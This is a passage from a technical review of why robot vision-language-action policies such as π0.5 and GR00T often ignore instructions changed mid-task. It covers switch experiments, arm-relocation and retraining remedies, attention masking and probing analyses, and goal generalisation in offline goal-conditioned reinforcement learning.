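| π0.5, stove bowl to cabinet bowl | 20 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| π0.5, cabinet bowl to stove bowl | 20 | 19 | 10 | 0 |

Later switches almost never worked. π0 succeeded in one of 560 trials when the instruction changed at step 15 or later, and π0.5 succeeded in none of 520 trials when it changed at step 20 or later. Without a switch, the gripper closed on the bowl after a median of 37 to 51 steps, so the robots stopped following new instructions about 30 to 40 steps before they touched anything.

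Delay does not explain why these policies rarely switch to the new instruction. They plan a short sequence of actions and carry out several before planning again, so a few old actions may still be waiting when the instruction changes. Discarding those actions raised π0.5's success rate only from 1.2% to 3.8%.

When the instruction changed between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 completed the old task in 71.9% of trials and neither task in 26.9%. π0 split about evenly between these two outcomes. Completing the old task is clearer evidence that the robot ignored the new instruction, because a robot that completes neither task may have responded to the new instruction but failed to find a way to the other bowl.

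### A new object or a new destination

In the Goal kitchen, π0.5 followed all 64 instruction switches made at the start of an episode. When the new task involved a different object, it followed 12 of 48 switches at step 20, 7 of 48 at step 40 and 1 of 48 at step 60. When the new task was to take the same bowl to a different place, it followed 48 of 48 switches up to step 40 and 14 of 16 at step 60. These switches failed at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

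The contrast fits how much of the task can be inferred from the robot's state at each moment. An arm approaching the bowl indicates that the task involves the bowl, but not where the bowl should go, so the policy still needs the instruction later to place it. A policy that stopped using language after a fixed time would have failed at both kinds of switch.

Changes of destination are also easier because at step 20 the robot can continue its current movement and only has to head for the new destination once it has picked up the bowl. The 48 successes show that π0.5 still uses its instruction at the next point where the tasks differ, but not that it can abandon a movement under way.

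### How much of the instruction reaches the action

The transmission ratio is the share of the necessary change of direction that appears in the next actions. For π0.5 on the two-bowl tasks, it fell from about 0.9 at the start to 0.42 at step 10 and almost zero at step 20, and was 0.13 at step 30. Over the same period, the action-generating part's attention to the instruction stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its initial value. In one run at step 30, "cabinet" still received more attention than any other word of the new instruction, but all 16 short action sequences that Li and colleagues sampled under each instruction headed for the bowl on the stove. The new words therefore reached the action-generating part, but at step 30 they produced only about an eighth of the required change, for example 1.3 cm when 10 cm was needed.

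A moderate ratio is not enough to redirect the agent either. π0.5's ratio recovered to 0.45 by step 60, about the level that π0 kept during the approach and the grasp, but the switches still failed almost every time. This is probably because a partial turn leaves the arm closer to the old object than to the new one, so the next plan again favours the old task.

Two other preprints found a similar weakening by different methods. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions three VLAs produced from the same observation under the old and new instructions. The difference shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its initial size before the gripper reached the object. *DeRail* traced four instructions through π0.5 at two moments of one run. In the language part of the network, the instructions were about 95% as distinct near the object as they had been earlier, but in the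 action-generating part they were only 16% to 19% as distinct.

### Moving the arm and keeping the policy

If the arm's position determines the task, moving the arm should change the task. Li and colleagues built a remedy on this idea, which they call Wormhole:

1. They store successful runs of the new task and keep the arm positions from before the grasp.
2. When the instruction changes, a program chooses a target among these positions, weighing the distance to it against the steps that would remain afterwards.
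3. A script opens the gripper, lifts the arm, carries it across and lowers it to the target, which takes a median of 43 steps.
4. The unchanged policy continues from there under the new instruction.

Relocating the arm this way raised π0.5's success from 1.2% to 93.1% of 160 switches. The simpler script, which only returned the arm to its initial pose, reached 90.0%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. For π0 the figures were 93.1% and 83.8%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. In the Goal kitchen, the simpler script was clearly better for switches at step 20, with 97.9% against 70.8% for π0.5, because the relocated arm sometimes stopped short of its target or the program calculated that no move was necessary. The elaborate choice of target, which uses optimal transport, made almost no difference. Success depended on how close the arm came to a suitable position. Across all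 the methods tried on π0.5, the robot completed the new task in 87.7% of trials when the policy took over within 3 cm of such a position, and in 3.4% when it took over more than 15 cm away.

These experiments reverse the swap test by keeping the new instruction fixed and moving the arm. Moving the arm changed which bowl the robot fetched, whereas changing the instruction without moving the arm almost never did. Once the robot had started, its situation affected its choice of bowl far more than its goal input did. The new instruction may still have contributed, because the policy received it after each move. Moving the arm while keeping the old instruction would show how much.

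Returning to the initial pose works for a different reason. The scene then fits both tasks again, so the policy uses its instruction to choose between them.

### Training on interrupted tasks

Another remedy is to train on recordings in which the instruction changes midway. Li and colleagues generated these without human demonstrators. After each switch, a script moved the arm above the newly requested bowl, and the released π0.5 finished the task. In many of their 596 successful recordings, the arm is near one bowl while the instruction asks for the other, a combination ordinary demonstrations lack.

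Ordinary imitation on these recordings raised π0.5's success on mid-task switches from 1.2% to 87.5%, with no script at test time. A modified version did slightly better. Its instruction can reach the action-generating part only through an added token (a unit of the network's input) that is trained to locate the named object. After the experimenters changed the point at which the script released the arm, this version followed 92.1% of switches, compared with 85.2% for ordinary imitation on the same data. In a separate set of trials, hiding the token from the action-generating part reduced success from over 90% to between 5% and 20%, so the token did carry the instruction to the action.

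The result covers only one pair of tasks, however, with the robot trained and tested on the same two bowls in simulation, and it transferred poorly to π0, which reached at most 62.5%. Results are more modest across ten tasks, which allow 90 different switches. Chen and colleagues looked for states where the instruction had little effect on the action and used a motion planner to connect them to other tasks. They trained the policy on the resulting movements, then on its own successful switches. This raised the success rate across ten LIBERO tasks by about ten percentage points. In a real kitchen, their method did 2.2 times as well as a policy trained only on recordings of humans operating the robot.

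*SwitchVLA* (2025), an earlier preprint, changed the policy's inputs as well, to include the previous instruction, the current one and an estimate of whether the robot is in contact with something. The policy then predicts whether to carry on, reverse its recent actions or advance towards the new goal. Most VLAs receive only the current instruction, so they have no direct sign that it has changed.

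### Practised movements and unfamiliar positions

*DeRail* suggests instead that the robot falls back on practised movements. In demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so seeing the gripper there may be enough to trigger the grasp. The experimenters tested this by starting OpenVLA-OFT partway to a bowl with the instruction "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It still did so in 17 trials when they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, but in none when they froze both camera images at the start of the episode.

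An agent can also drift toward a task that nobody requested. When the arm started 5 or 10 cm above its usual initial pose and was again instructed to remain still, it ended every trial closest to the demonstrations for turning on the stove.

This account mostly complements that of Li and colleagues. Redundancy explains why training doesn't correct a policy that ignores its instruction, and practised movements explain what the policy does instead. *DeRail* also rules out the explanation that traces of the old instruction remain in the policy's memory. In its tests on CALVIN, another simulator, the robot started from a saved position partway through one task and received only the instruction for another, so the policy had never received the old instruction. π0.5's success rate still fell from 23.3% at the earliest starting positions to 0.8% at the latest.

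A more serious difficulty, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that the robot may have no practice in starting the new task from where it is. In their tests of 71 switches between objects in the Goal kitchen, π0.5 succeeded in 29.9% of trials when the instruction changed at step 30, 22.9% at step 60 and 25.1% after the robot had finished the old task. An unfinished task cannot explain the low success rate after completion. Those switches failed more often the further the gripper was tilted from its angle in the demonstrations of the new task (a correlation of −0.80 across the ten starting tasks).

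Lack of practice could also explain some of the two-bowl failures. Neither remedy rules this out, because relocation puts the arm in a familiar position, and training on switching data teaches the robot the route to the new object as well as attention to the instruction. But a robot that merely lacked a route would not be expected to complete the old task smoothly, as π0.5 did in 71.9% of trials, so neglect of the instruction better explains those trials. Lack of practice probably matters more for switches after completion and for trials in which the robot stalled.

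The studies also differ on how much influence the instruction retains. *DeRail* reports that amplifying the difference between π0's actions under the new instruction and its actions under the old one raised its success on CALVIN from 6.7% to 35.4%. Wang and colleagues gained at most 3.6 points on average from a related method in the Goal kitchen.

A general inability to change course is unlikely to explain why an agent ignores a new instruction. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), a preprint on ten policies, compared changes that were in place when an instruction began with the same changes made mid-motion. For physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm, the timing made no detectable difference. The main tests did not include revised instructions, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that policies can correct a movement in response to the image.

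Small tests on real robot arms show the same weakness. In *DeRail*, π0 had to switch between a red and a blue block, and succeeded in 14 of 40 trials when the switch came at step 20 and 8 of 40 when it came at step 30. Wang and colleagues tested π0.5 on seven switches, with five trials per switch at each stage of the movement. It completed the new task in 42.9% of trials when the instruction changed during the approach, and in 14.3% when it changed just before the grasp.

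### Telling the robot to stop

A robot needs no route to another object to obey a command to stop, so lack of practice with a route cannot explain a failure to stop. *DeRail* describes training OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short recordings in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm stayed at its starting position, which varied across the workspace. The experimenters then let the robot begin ordinary tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" after 5 to 25 steps. Over the next 20 steps, the gripper travelled 7.9 cm on average. In all 50 trials, the gripper was more than 10 cm from where it had received the command after 100 steps.

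The recordings had paired the command with many arm positions, so adding contrasting examples does not guarantee that a policy will use its instruction. There may have been too few recordings, or too few that showed a gripper about to grasp something, when the sight of the object seems to have the strongest effect.

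## If the network encodes the instruction, why does the action not follow it?

All the robots that failed to switch or stop had received the new instruction, so it must have lost its influence somewhere between the input and the motors. Researchers have looked for that point by reading the network's activity and by blocking or replacing parts of it.

### Attention, masks and probes

A VLA represents its input as tokens, each a long list of numbers. Some tokens stand for patches of the camera images and some for pieces of the instruction. Models such as π0.5 also have action tokens, which stand for the movements the model is about to make. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens, and these weights are called attention. Masking a connection means setting its weight to zero. If the connections from the instruction tokens to the action tokens are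 masked in every layer, the action tokens can receive information from the instruction only through other tokens.

For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each number in such a list by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Experimenters test the probe on examples they didn't use to train it.

A toy network shows why a successful probe proves so little. Suppose x is +1 in a scene that always went with the bowl and −1 in one that always went with the bottle. Suppose y is +1 when the instruction names the bowl and −1 when it names the bottle. The next layer computes

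movement = 3x + 0.1y

and the arm goes for the bowl if the result is positive. A probe that looks at y identifies the named object every time. Changing the instruction also shifts the movement by 0.2, so the robot is sensitive to language. But the sign of the result always depends on x, so the arm always goes for the scene's usual object. The probe finds y without measuring the weight that the rest of the network gives it.

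### The instruction is readable but the scene outweighs it

*Encoded but Not in Control*, an October 2026 preprint by Jiang and colleagues, describes policies that behave much like this toy network. The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the camera image will change. Each of LIBERO-Object's ten scenes contains the original target and five other objects that the robot could pick up. The researchers changed the instruction to name each of the five in turn and kept everything else the same. The last column gives success at the original task in a separate test where the instruction was an unrelated sentence.

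| Policy | Went for the named object | Went for the original target | Completed the original task | Completed the original task after an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% | 52.8% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% | 49.2% |

With their usual instructions, all four completed at least 98% of these tasks. Results on real robots were similar. Across six scenes, π0.5 went for the named object in 10.8% of trials and the original one in 80.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 4.2% and 94.2%.

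All four policies did the original task more often when the instruction named the wrong object than when it was an unrelated sentence. They seem to need a familiar kind of sentence, while the object it names matters much less. Replacing object names with random nouns also had a small effect, with success between 83.4% and 96.6%, but that result is weaker than it looks because the experimenters' list of object names lacks "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "dressing" and "juice". So in half of the ten tasks, apparently only "basket" changed and the target's name stayed in the instruction.

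The wording also affected the movements while the network was still computing them. These policies refine random noise into a plan over several steps. At each layer and step, Jiang and colleagues used the network's output stage to convert its activity into a provisional plan, and measured how far this plan differed from the one under the original instruction. In all four models, naming something outside the scene generally changed the plan least, naming another visible object changed it more, and an unrelated sentence changed it most. This is weak evidence because it comes from one successful run per model. Like mutual information, the measure gives the size of a change but not its direction.

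Linear probes on the instruction tokens, where one would expect the object's name to survive, identified the named object with almost perfect accuracy in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This shows that the network doesn't erase the name from these tokens, but it doesn't establish that the name reaches the action tokens or that the network has found the object in the image. The instruction tokens also encoded which scene the robot was in, so they contained information from the image as well.

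Jiang and colleagues then estimated what share of the attention-weighted information entering the action tokens came from the instruction. For π0.5, it was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin 2.0. They consider these shares small, but it is hard to know what share would be enough for the action to follow the instruction. On the real robot, GR00T N1.7 had a larger share than π0.5 (13.5% against 9.7%) but went for the named object less often.

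Their last analysis compares the instruction tokens before and after fine-tuning. In π0.5, instructions that named the same object produced similar activity before fine-tuning. Afterwards, activity in the middle layers grouped by scene instead. To put numbers on this, they broke the activity down into 12 components and calculated, for each one,

- U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)
- U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

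R² is the share of a component's variation that a given set of labels explains, so U_target is the share that the named object explains once the scene is known. After fine-tuning, U_target fell and U_scene rose for all 12 components, in every layer that Jiang and colleagues analysed from the second onwards. One would expect this after training on scenes that each had only one task. They say that none of these analyses establishes a cause.

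### Two ways to end up at the wrong object

Knowing where the arm was heading helps identify the cause. A robot that goes for the wrong object when asked for the butter may be doing the scene's usual task, or it may be going to where the butter stood in training. The November 2026 preprint *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes a test that distinguishes these cases. In LIBERO-Object, each task's target stood at one of two fixed places during training. The experimenters chose five scenes and paired each with a request for a different object, so that three places differed: where the scene's original target stood, where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, and where the requested object stood during the test. They recorded where the gripper first closed in 100 or 200 episodes per model.

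| Model | At the scene's original target | Where the named object stood in training | On the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

The first three models followed a scene shortcut, doing the scene's usual task whatever the instruction. The π models mostly followed an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction retrieves a memorized location. A test that only checked whether the instruction changed the movement would have rated the π models far above the others, but even π0.5 almost never closed its gripper on the requested object.

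The second test kept the usual instruction but swapped the positions of the target and another object. Both shortcuts lead to the same place in this setup, so the test can't distinguish them, but it shows whether a model can find an object that has moved. Five of the models closed the gripper at the target's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the target. π0.5 closed it on the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

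### Does π0.5 know where the object is?

Those 42 episodes suggest that π0.5 can connect a name to an object in the current image. The experimenters looked for this connection by measuring attention from the object's name to the image patches. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on it rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the object received 6.4 times the image's average attention when the instruction named it, but only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named something else. In the four other models they measured, attention from the object's name was at most 1.5 times the average.

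The difference between π0.5 and π0 appears before fine-tuning on LIBERO. PaliGemma, the vision-language model Physical Intelligence used as the base for both, also directs attention to the moved object. After general robot training but before LIBERO fine-tuning, π0.5 still does this, but π0 does not. Training on a few narrow tasks therefore can't be the only reason some policies stop attending to named objects.

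*Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares five objects in detail. For the alphabet soup, the butter, the chocolate pudding and the orange juice, the object's own name drew more attention to it than any other name did, in every frame. Jiang and colleagues give an example that seems to conflict with this, in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce when the instruction changed to BBQ sauce. But BBQ sauce is a poor example, because it is the only one of the five objects whose own name did not draw more attention to it than other names did.

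### Blocking one route at a time

If π0.5 has roughly located the object, it may fail to use this information, or something else may override it. Masking can separate these possibilities. The instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens by two routes. The action tokens can take it in directly, or they can take in image tokens that have already received it. This second route is where a name can combine with what the camera sees. The experimenters masked each route in turn, with the target moved as before:

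| Route that the mask blocked | First closed on the moved target | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The second column leaves out two of the five tasks, in which the moved target stood where other tasks had their targets in training, because there the arm could have reached it by habit. (This is why the count without a mask is 29 here and not 42, and why completed tasks can outnumber the reaches.)

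Blocking the route through the image eliminated every reach to the moved object, so π0.5 does use the information it encodes about the object's position. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches, so that route must normally pull the arm towards the old place. Most of this increase disappeared when both routes were blocked, so the extra reaches depended on the route through the image. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches when neither route was blocked, 0 when the image route was blocked and 71 when the direct route was blocked.

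In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. The object in these scenes is in its memorized position, so both routes lead to the same movement, and training on such scenes does not favor either route. The routes conflict only when someone moves the object.

To find out what the direct route carries, the experimenters gave the action tokens a different instruction from the one they gave the image tokens. In a task where a can of alphabet soup had been moved, π0.5 went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes with its normal instruction and reached for the soup in 21. When the action tokens received another object's instruction, it went to the old place in only 9 episodes and reached for the soup in 41. In a task with orange juice, giving the action tokens another object's instruction sent the gripper to that object's training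 place in 16 of 50 episodes, and without that instruction it never went there. When the action tokens kept that instruction and the image tokens received none, the gripper went there in all 50. The direct route therefore seems to carry remembered places, though not for every object, since the orange juice's own instruction did not send the gripper to the juice's training place.

It is less clear why the movement so often goes to the remembered place, but distance seems to matter. In another set of scenes, π0.5 first moved towards the target in all trials when the target had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond 30 cm. Attention from the object's name stayed on the object at any distance, but attention from the action tokens weakened as the gripper got further away. The preprint suggests that vision may be able to correct a movement near its end but not redirect one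 that has started towards the wrong place.

Neither mask made π0 reach for the moved object, which fits the lack of any sign that π0 had located it. π0 and π0.5 can therefore make the same mistake for different reasons, and only π0.5 would benefit from a weaker tendency to reach towards old locations.

### Do the two preprints disagree about π0.5?

After the instruction was changed, π0.5 still went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials in Jiang and colleagues' study but 18% in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Both figures come from LIBERO-Object, but the first suggests a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut.

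The wording can't explain the difference, because both groups used the training sentence and changed only the object's name. The checkpoint probably doesn't explain it either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* names Physical Intelligence's public checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues don't name theirs, but their rule was to use a public checkpoint fine-tuned on all of LIBERO if one existed, so they probably used the same one.

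The choice of scenes explains part of it. Jiang and colleagues named all five alternatives in all ten scenes, for a total of 50 swaps. Comparing their list of objects with the places in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* shows that, in 20 of the 50, the original target stood exactly where the newly named object had been in training. An arm that went to the remembered place would reach the original target, and an observer would record a scene shortcut. The five scenes in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* exclude such cases.

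But this doesn't explain the whole disagreement. If π0.5 had behaved in all 50 swaps as it did in the five selected scenes, it would have ended up at the original target in about 97% of trials in those 20 swaps and 18% in the other 30. That is roughly half of all trials, far below 86.5%. Differences in scoring can't explain the gap, since π0.5 completed the original task in 69.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials. The rest of the disagreement is unexplained. Rerunning all 50 swaps with the public checkpoint and recording where the gripper first closes would show whether an unnoticed difference between the models is responsible.

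The two papers agree on obedience itself. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also reports one swap in each of the ten scenes, taken from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO. π0.5 reached the named object in 13.0% of these episodes, the same figure as in Jiang and colleagues. Of the 65 successful reaches, 50 came from a single swap to the alphabet soup. π0 also reached the soup every time but never reached any other object that these swaps named, so the soup was probably in its old place. The 13.0% may therefore overstate how often π0.5 followed the instruction.

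### Copying activity from one run to another

Instead of blocking a connection, one can copy activity between runs. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, an October preprint, did this with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's long tasks and ran each model twice at the same moment, once with the original instruction and once with an altered one. They then repeated the altered run with the activity of one layer copied from the original run. The effect of layer ℓ is

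effect(ℓ) = error with the copied activity − error without it

where the error measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded demonstration. If copying a layer greatly reduces the error, the instruction affects the movement through that layer. They applied this to the part of each network that generates actions.

They replaced words with synonyms or with more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the text. Both models reacted most strongly to reversed directions and also strongly to missing text, but comparatively little to general words or absent objects. The weak reaction to absent objects fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that naming an absent object changed the provisional plans least, and Zhao and colleagues' trials, in which π0.5 nearly always reached for something when the named object was missing.

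In GR00T N1.7, the effect was concentrated in early layers that receive information from the vision-language model. In π0.5, it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and the models' designs as a hypothesis, because the models differ in many other ways.

Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on GR00T N1.7's predictions while barely changing the overall pattern of its activity. But in Jiang and colleagues' swaps, a perfectly readable difference had little effect on which object the robot chose. So neither the size of an internal difference nor how easily a probe can detect it is a good guide to its effect on behaviour. Wulff and Cangelosi's measure compares predictions with the demonstration for the original instruction, so it can locate the influence of language but can't show whether the model interpreted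 the altered instruction correctly.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes how Swann and colleagues (2026) copied the activity of π0.5's image tokens from a run with a different instruction. This could redirect the robot arm to the other run's target, which is direct evidence that image tokens can carry a target's location in a form the policy can act on. The team also found the location in later text tokens. Other researchers steer by shifting a policy's activity in a direction calculated from labelled runs, or by supplying the target's position from outside. Pathway-separated guidance, a remedy based on the two masks, needs neither labelled runs nor an outside source for the position.

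### Is a masked network still the same network?

π0.5 never had a mask during training. Its action tokens always received the instruction directly, and every later layer adapted to that. A mask, or a mixture of activity from two runs, may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and what it does there may reveal little about how it normally works. The objection is most serious when an intervention makes a robot fail, because almost any damage would do that.

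*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports several results that count against damage as the explanation. Completed tasks rose from 15 to 81 while performance in familiar scenes stayed intact, which damage would not be expected to cause. A milder mask, which only kept the image tokens from receiving the target's name, also reduced the reaches to 0. The arm could still move, since it went to the old place as often as before. In the soup task, the action tokens worked just as well with another object's ordinary instruction as with none, even though that instruction conflicted with the one the rest of the network received. Both instructions were of a familiar kind.

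The masks also passed two technical checks. With nothing blocked, the modified program produced exactly the same actions as the released model. When the direct route was blocked, changing what it would have carried did not affect the planned movements. These checks confirm that the masks block the right connections, but they do not test whether the resulting state is natural.

One result supports the objection. Without a mask, π0 never closed its gripper at the other of the two places where targets stood in training. When the mask blocked the route through the image, π0 did so in 72 of 200 episodes, so the mask had created a habit that the normal policy did not show. In two tasks the moved target happened to be at that place, and π0's completed tasks rose from 0 to 22. The record of where the gripper closed shows that π0 had gone to a different familiar place. From the success counts alone,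 the mask would seem to have helped π0 in the same way as π0.5.

The two routes also overlap. The image tokens may bias the action towards remembered positions too, and the instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the action tokens receive them. The masking experiments are therefore evidence of the overall effect of each route in π0.5, in simulated scenes with one robot arm. They don't show that one route contains only the object's current position and the other only its remembered position.

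## What do agents do with goals they never trained on?

Most of the swaps so far used goals the robot had practised, if only in another scene. People will also give agents goals that appear nowhere in training, such as a spot on the table where no demonstration ended. An agent that fails at such a goal may have pursued a familiar one instead, or attempted the new one and fallen short. We can't tell which happened from the success rate, and usually can't from the average return either.

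### One rule or a list of labels

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which a point moves freely over a flat surface towards a goal position g. The best policy is to move by g − s, the difference between the goal and the current position s, but by at most 1 per step in each dimension. An agent that had learned this rule could reach any position, including those it had never practised reaching.

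A network can also memorize a separate response to each training goal ("for goal 1 go up, for goal 2 go left"). If each goal is given as a separate label, training never adjusts the weights for labels it leaves out, so the response to a new label is arbitrary. Coordinates are better because they encode how goals relate to each other, for instance that one target lies two squares to the right of another, but the network may still not learn to subtract the agent's position from the goal's.

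Take a grid of seven columns and seven rows, with the agent starting at column 4, row 4. A new target can differ from the training targets in several ways:

- Interpolation: the training targets lie in odd-numbered columns and rows, and the new one is at column 2, row 6. It lies between familiar targets, so blending the responses to its neighbours gives roughly the right movement.
- Extrapolation: the training targets lie in columns 5 to 7, and the new one is in column 2, outside their range.
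- Combination: every training target shares the agent's starting row or column, so the agent only ever moves in a straight line. The new target, at column 6, row 2, combines a familiar column with a familiar row.

Agents can fail to extrapolate when part of the goal is redundant in training. If every training target lies to the right of the start, an agent that always moves right and uses only the distance to the target's column will have the same training loss as one that also uses the direction. If it starts in column 4 and the target is in column 2, it will move the correct distance in the wrong direction and end in column 6.

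### The study behind GOAT

Yang and colleagues compared methods for offline learning, in which an agent learns from fixed recordings and cannot try actions itself. Pessimistic value learning estimates the value of each action and lowers the estimate for actions missing from the recordings, so that the agent doesn't choose an action merely because its value was overestimated. Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, meaning that they did better than expected.

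In the point task, most of the recorded trajectories and goals lay on the upper half of a circle. The test goals covered the whole circle and a second circle twice as wide. Plots of the agents' paths show that, after learning from clean expert data, a pessimistic method (CQL with hindsight relabelling) stayed in the upper half instead of heading for goals in the lower half. With enough varied data, it generalised relatively well. Plain imitation also generalised well from clean data, but with noisy data it copied the noise. Weighted imitation did well with both kinds of data.

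Yang and colleagues then tested simulated robot arms and a robot hand on nine tasks with familiar goals and 17 with unfamiliar ones. For example, if the recordings showed a box only on the right side of a table, the tests would place the box, its target or both on the left. Their method, GOAT, extends WGCSL, an earlier form of weighted imitation.

| Method | Type | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar as share of familiar |
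|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT (best version) | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| CQL with relabelling | Pessimistic | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| GCSL | Imitation with relabelling | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Behavioural cloning | Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises better than pessimistic value learning. The results for GOAT and WGCSL support this, but GoFAR did worse than CQL on unfamiliar goals. The last column suggests that CQL lost about as much as WGCSL, though this comparison is rough because the two averages weight the tasks differently. Much of CQL's low score seems to come from tasks it could hardly do even with familiar goals, as in the two sliding tasks, where it succeeded in only 20% and 44% of those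 trials.

Success also depends on how the new goals differ from the trained ones. In a lifting task, CQL succeeded in 92% of trials on the trained side of the table and 82% to 86% on the untrained side. When the target was higher than in training, CQL's success rate fell from 100% to 44.6%, while that of GOAT's best version fell from 99.3% to 78.3%.

The theory behind GOAT gives an upper bound on how much return a policy loses on the test goals, compared with an expert:

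lost return ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × (imitation error + expert gap + shift + sampling error)

R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. The imitation error measures how badly the policy copies the weighted recordings, and the expert gap measures how far those recordings are from expert behaviour. The shift is the difference between the training and test distributions of states and goals. Weighting by advantage narrows the expert gap, and relabelling adds data, which shrinks the sampling error. GOAT gives extra weight to uncertain state-goal pairs to reduce the shift. On this account, pessimism hurts generalisation because it discourages the agent from entering regions that the recordings don't cover.

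However, the bound guarantees nothing for entirely new goals. If the test pairs never occur in training, the shift takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound is at least 4R_max / (1 − γ)². This is more than any policy can lose, since with rewards between 0 and R_max the loss is at most R_max / (1 − γ). The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting improvements than for predicting what an agent will do in a new region.

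### Building symmetry into the network

Another approach builds part of the rule into the network. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Tangri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that encodes the state and action as one list of numbers and the goal as another. Training makes the two lists match closely when the action tends to lead to the goal. The paper then makes the network equivariant under rotation, meaning that if the whole scene rotates, including the goal, the action rotates with it.

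π(Rs, Rg) = R π(s, g)

They used eight rotations, in steps of 45 degrees. On the grid, this would rule out the agent that always goes right, because turning the scene by 180 degrees moves a target from the right to the left, and the agent would then have to go left.

Tangri and colleagues trained agents to push an object and to pick it up and place it, using only goals in one quadrant of the workspace (x and y offsets between 0 and r). They then tested the agents on goals from the whole workspace (offsets between −r and r). Both the equivariant agent and the standard one did worse than when they had trained on goals from the whole workspace. The equivariant agent still did better than the standard one, and its results varied less between training runs. They show the size of the drops only in a graph.

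This experiment doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The test area includes the training quadrant, so an agent that always succeeded there and never elsewhere would still score 25%. The policy also practised on goals drawn at random from states it had visited, so some of its training goals may have been outside the quadrant.

Separate scores for each quadrant would help explain the equivariant agent's drop. In a perfectly symmetric simulation, the agent should do equally well in all four. If it did, the drop would mean that narrower training had made it less skilled everywhere, not that it had failed to extend its behaviour to new goals.

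### Joining pieces of recorded routes

In a maze, an agent may have practised reaching a place, but never from where it is now. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) treats this as a problem of combination, where the agent is tested on a state and a goal that never occurred together in training. Solving it requires "stitching", or joining pieces of different recordings. The paper argues that one shouldn't expect methods based on supervised learning, such as imitation, to stitch, even with very large datasets and models. Ordinary relabelling doesn't help, because it replaces a state's goal with one from the same recording.

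OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, tests stitching directly. Each recording in its stitching data covers at most four blocks of a maze, but in the largest maze the test goal is up to 30 blocks away (*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, 2025).

In an October 2026 preprint, *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues generate the missing pairs of steps and goals. They train a model to predict which states could follow a given state and action if the behaviours in different recordings could be joined. The model learns its distant predictions partly from its own predictions at later states, so if one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, it can learn that C is reachable from A. During policy training, half of the goals come from the recordings and half from this model,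 so the first step out of A can appear with the goal C even though no recording went from A to C.

| OGBench tasks | Success with imitation alone | Success with imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Four point mazes, average | 31% | 79% |
| Largest point maze | 0% | 54% |
| Two mazes with image input, average | 29% | 56% |
| Three manipulation tasks, average | 13% | 52% |

*GoldenStart* (2026) describes one of the manipulation tasks as a grid of buttons that the agent must press to match a given pattern. Each press changes the colour of a button and its neighbours. With imagined goals, the policy solved 40% of these puzzles on a four-by-four grid.

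To check whether extra training goals were enough, Lawson and colleagues also generated goals with a model that learned only from futures within single recordings. This raised the average success rate in the point mazes only to 37%, so most of the improvement there came from the new combinations. But because the method works by adding the new pairs to training, we learn little from it about what a policy does with pairs it hasn't trained on. The success rates also don't show whether the imitation agent headed for the distant goal and got stuck, or instead went to a familiar place nearby.

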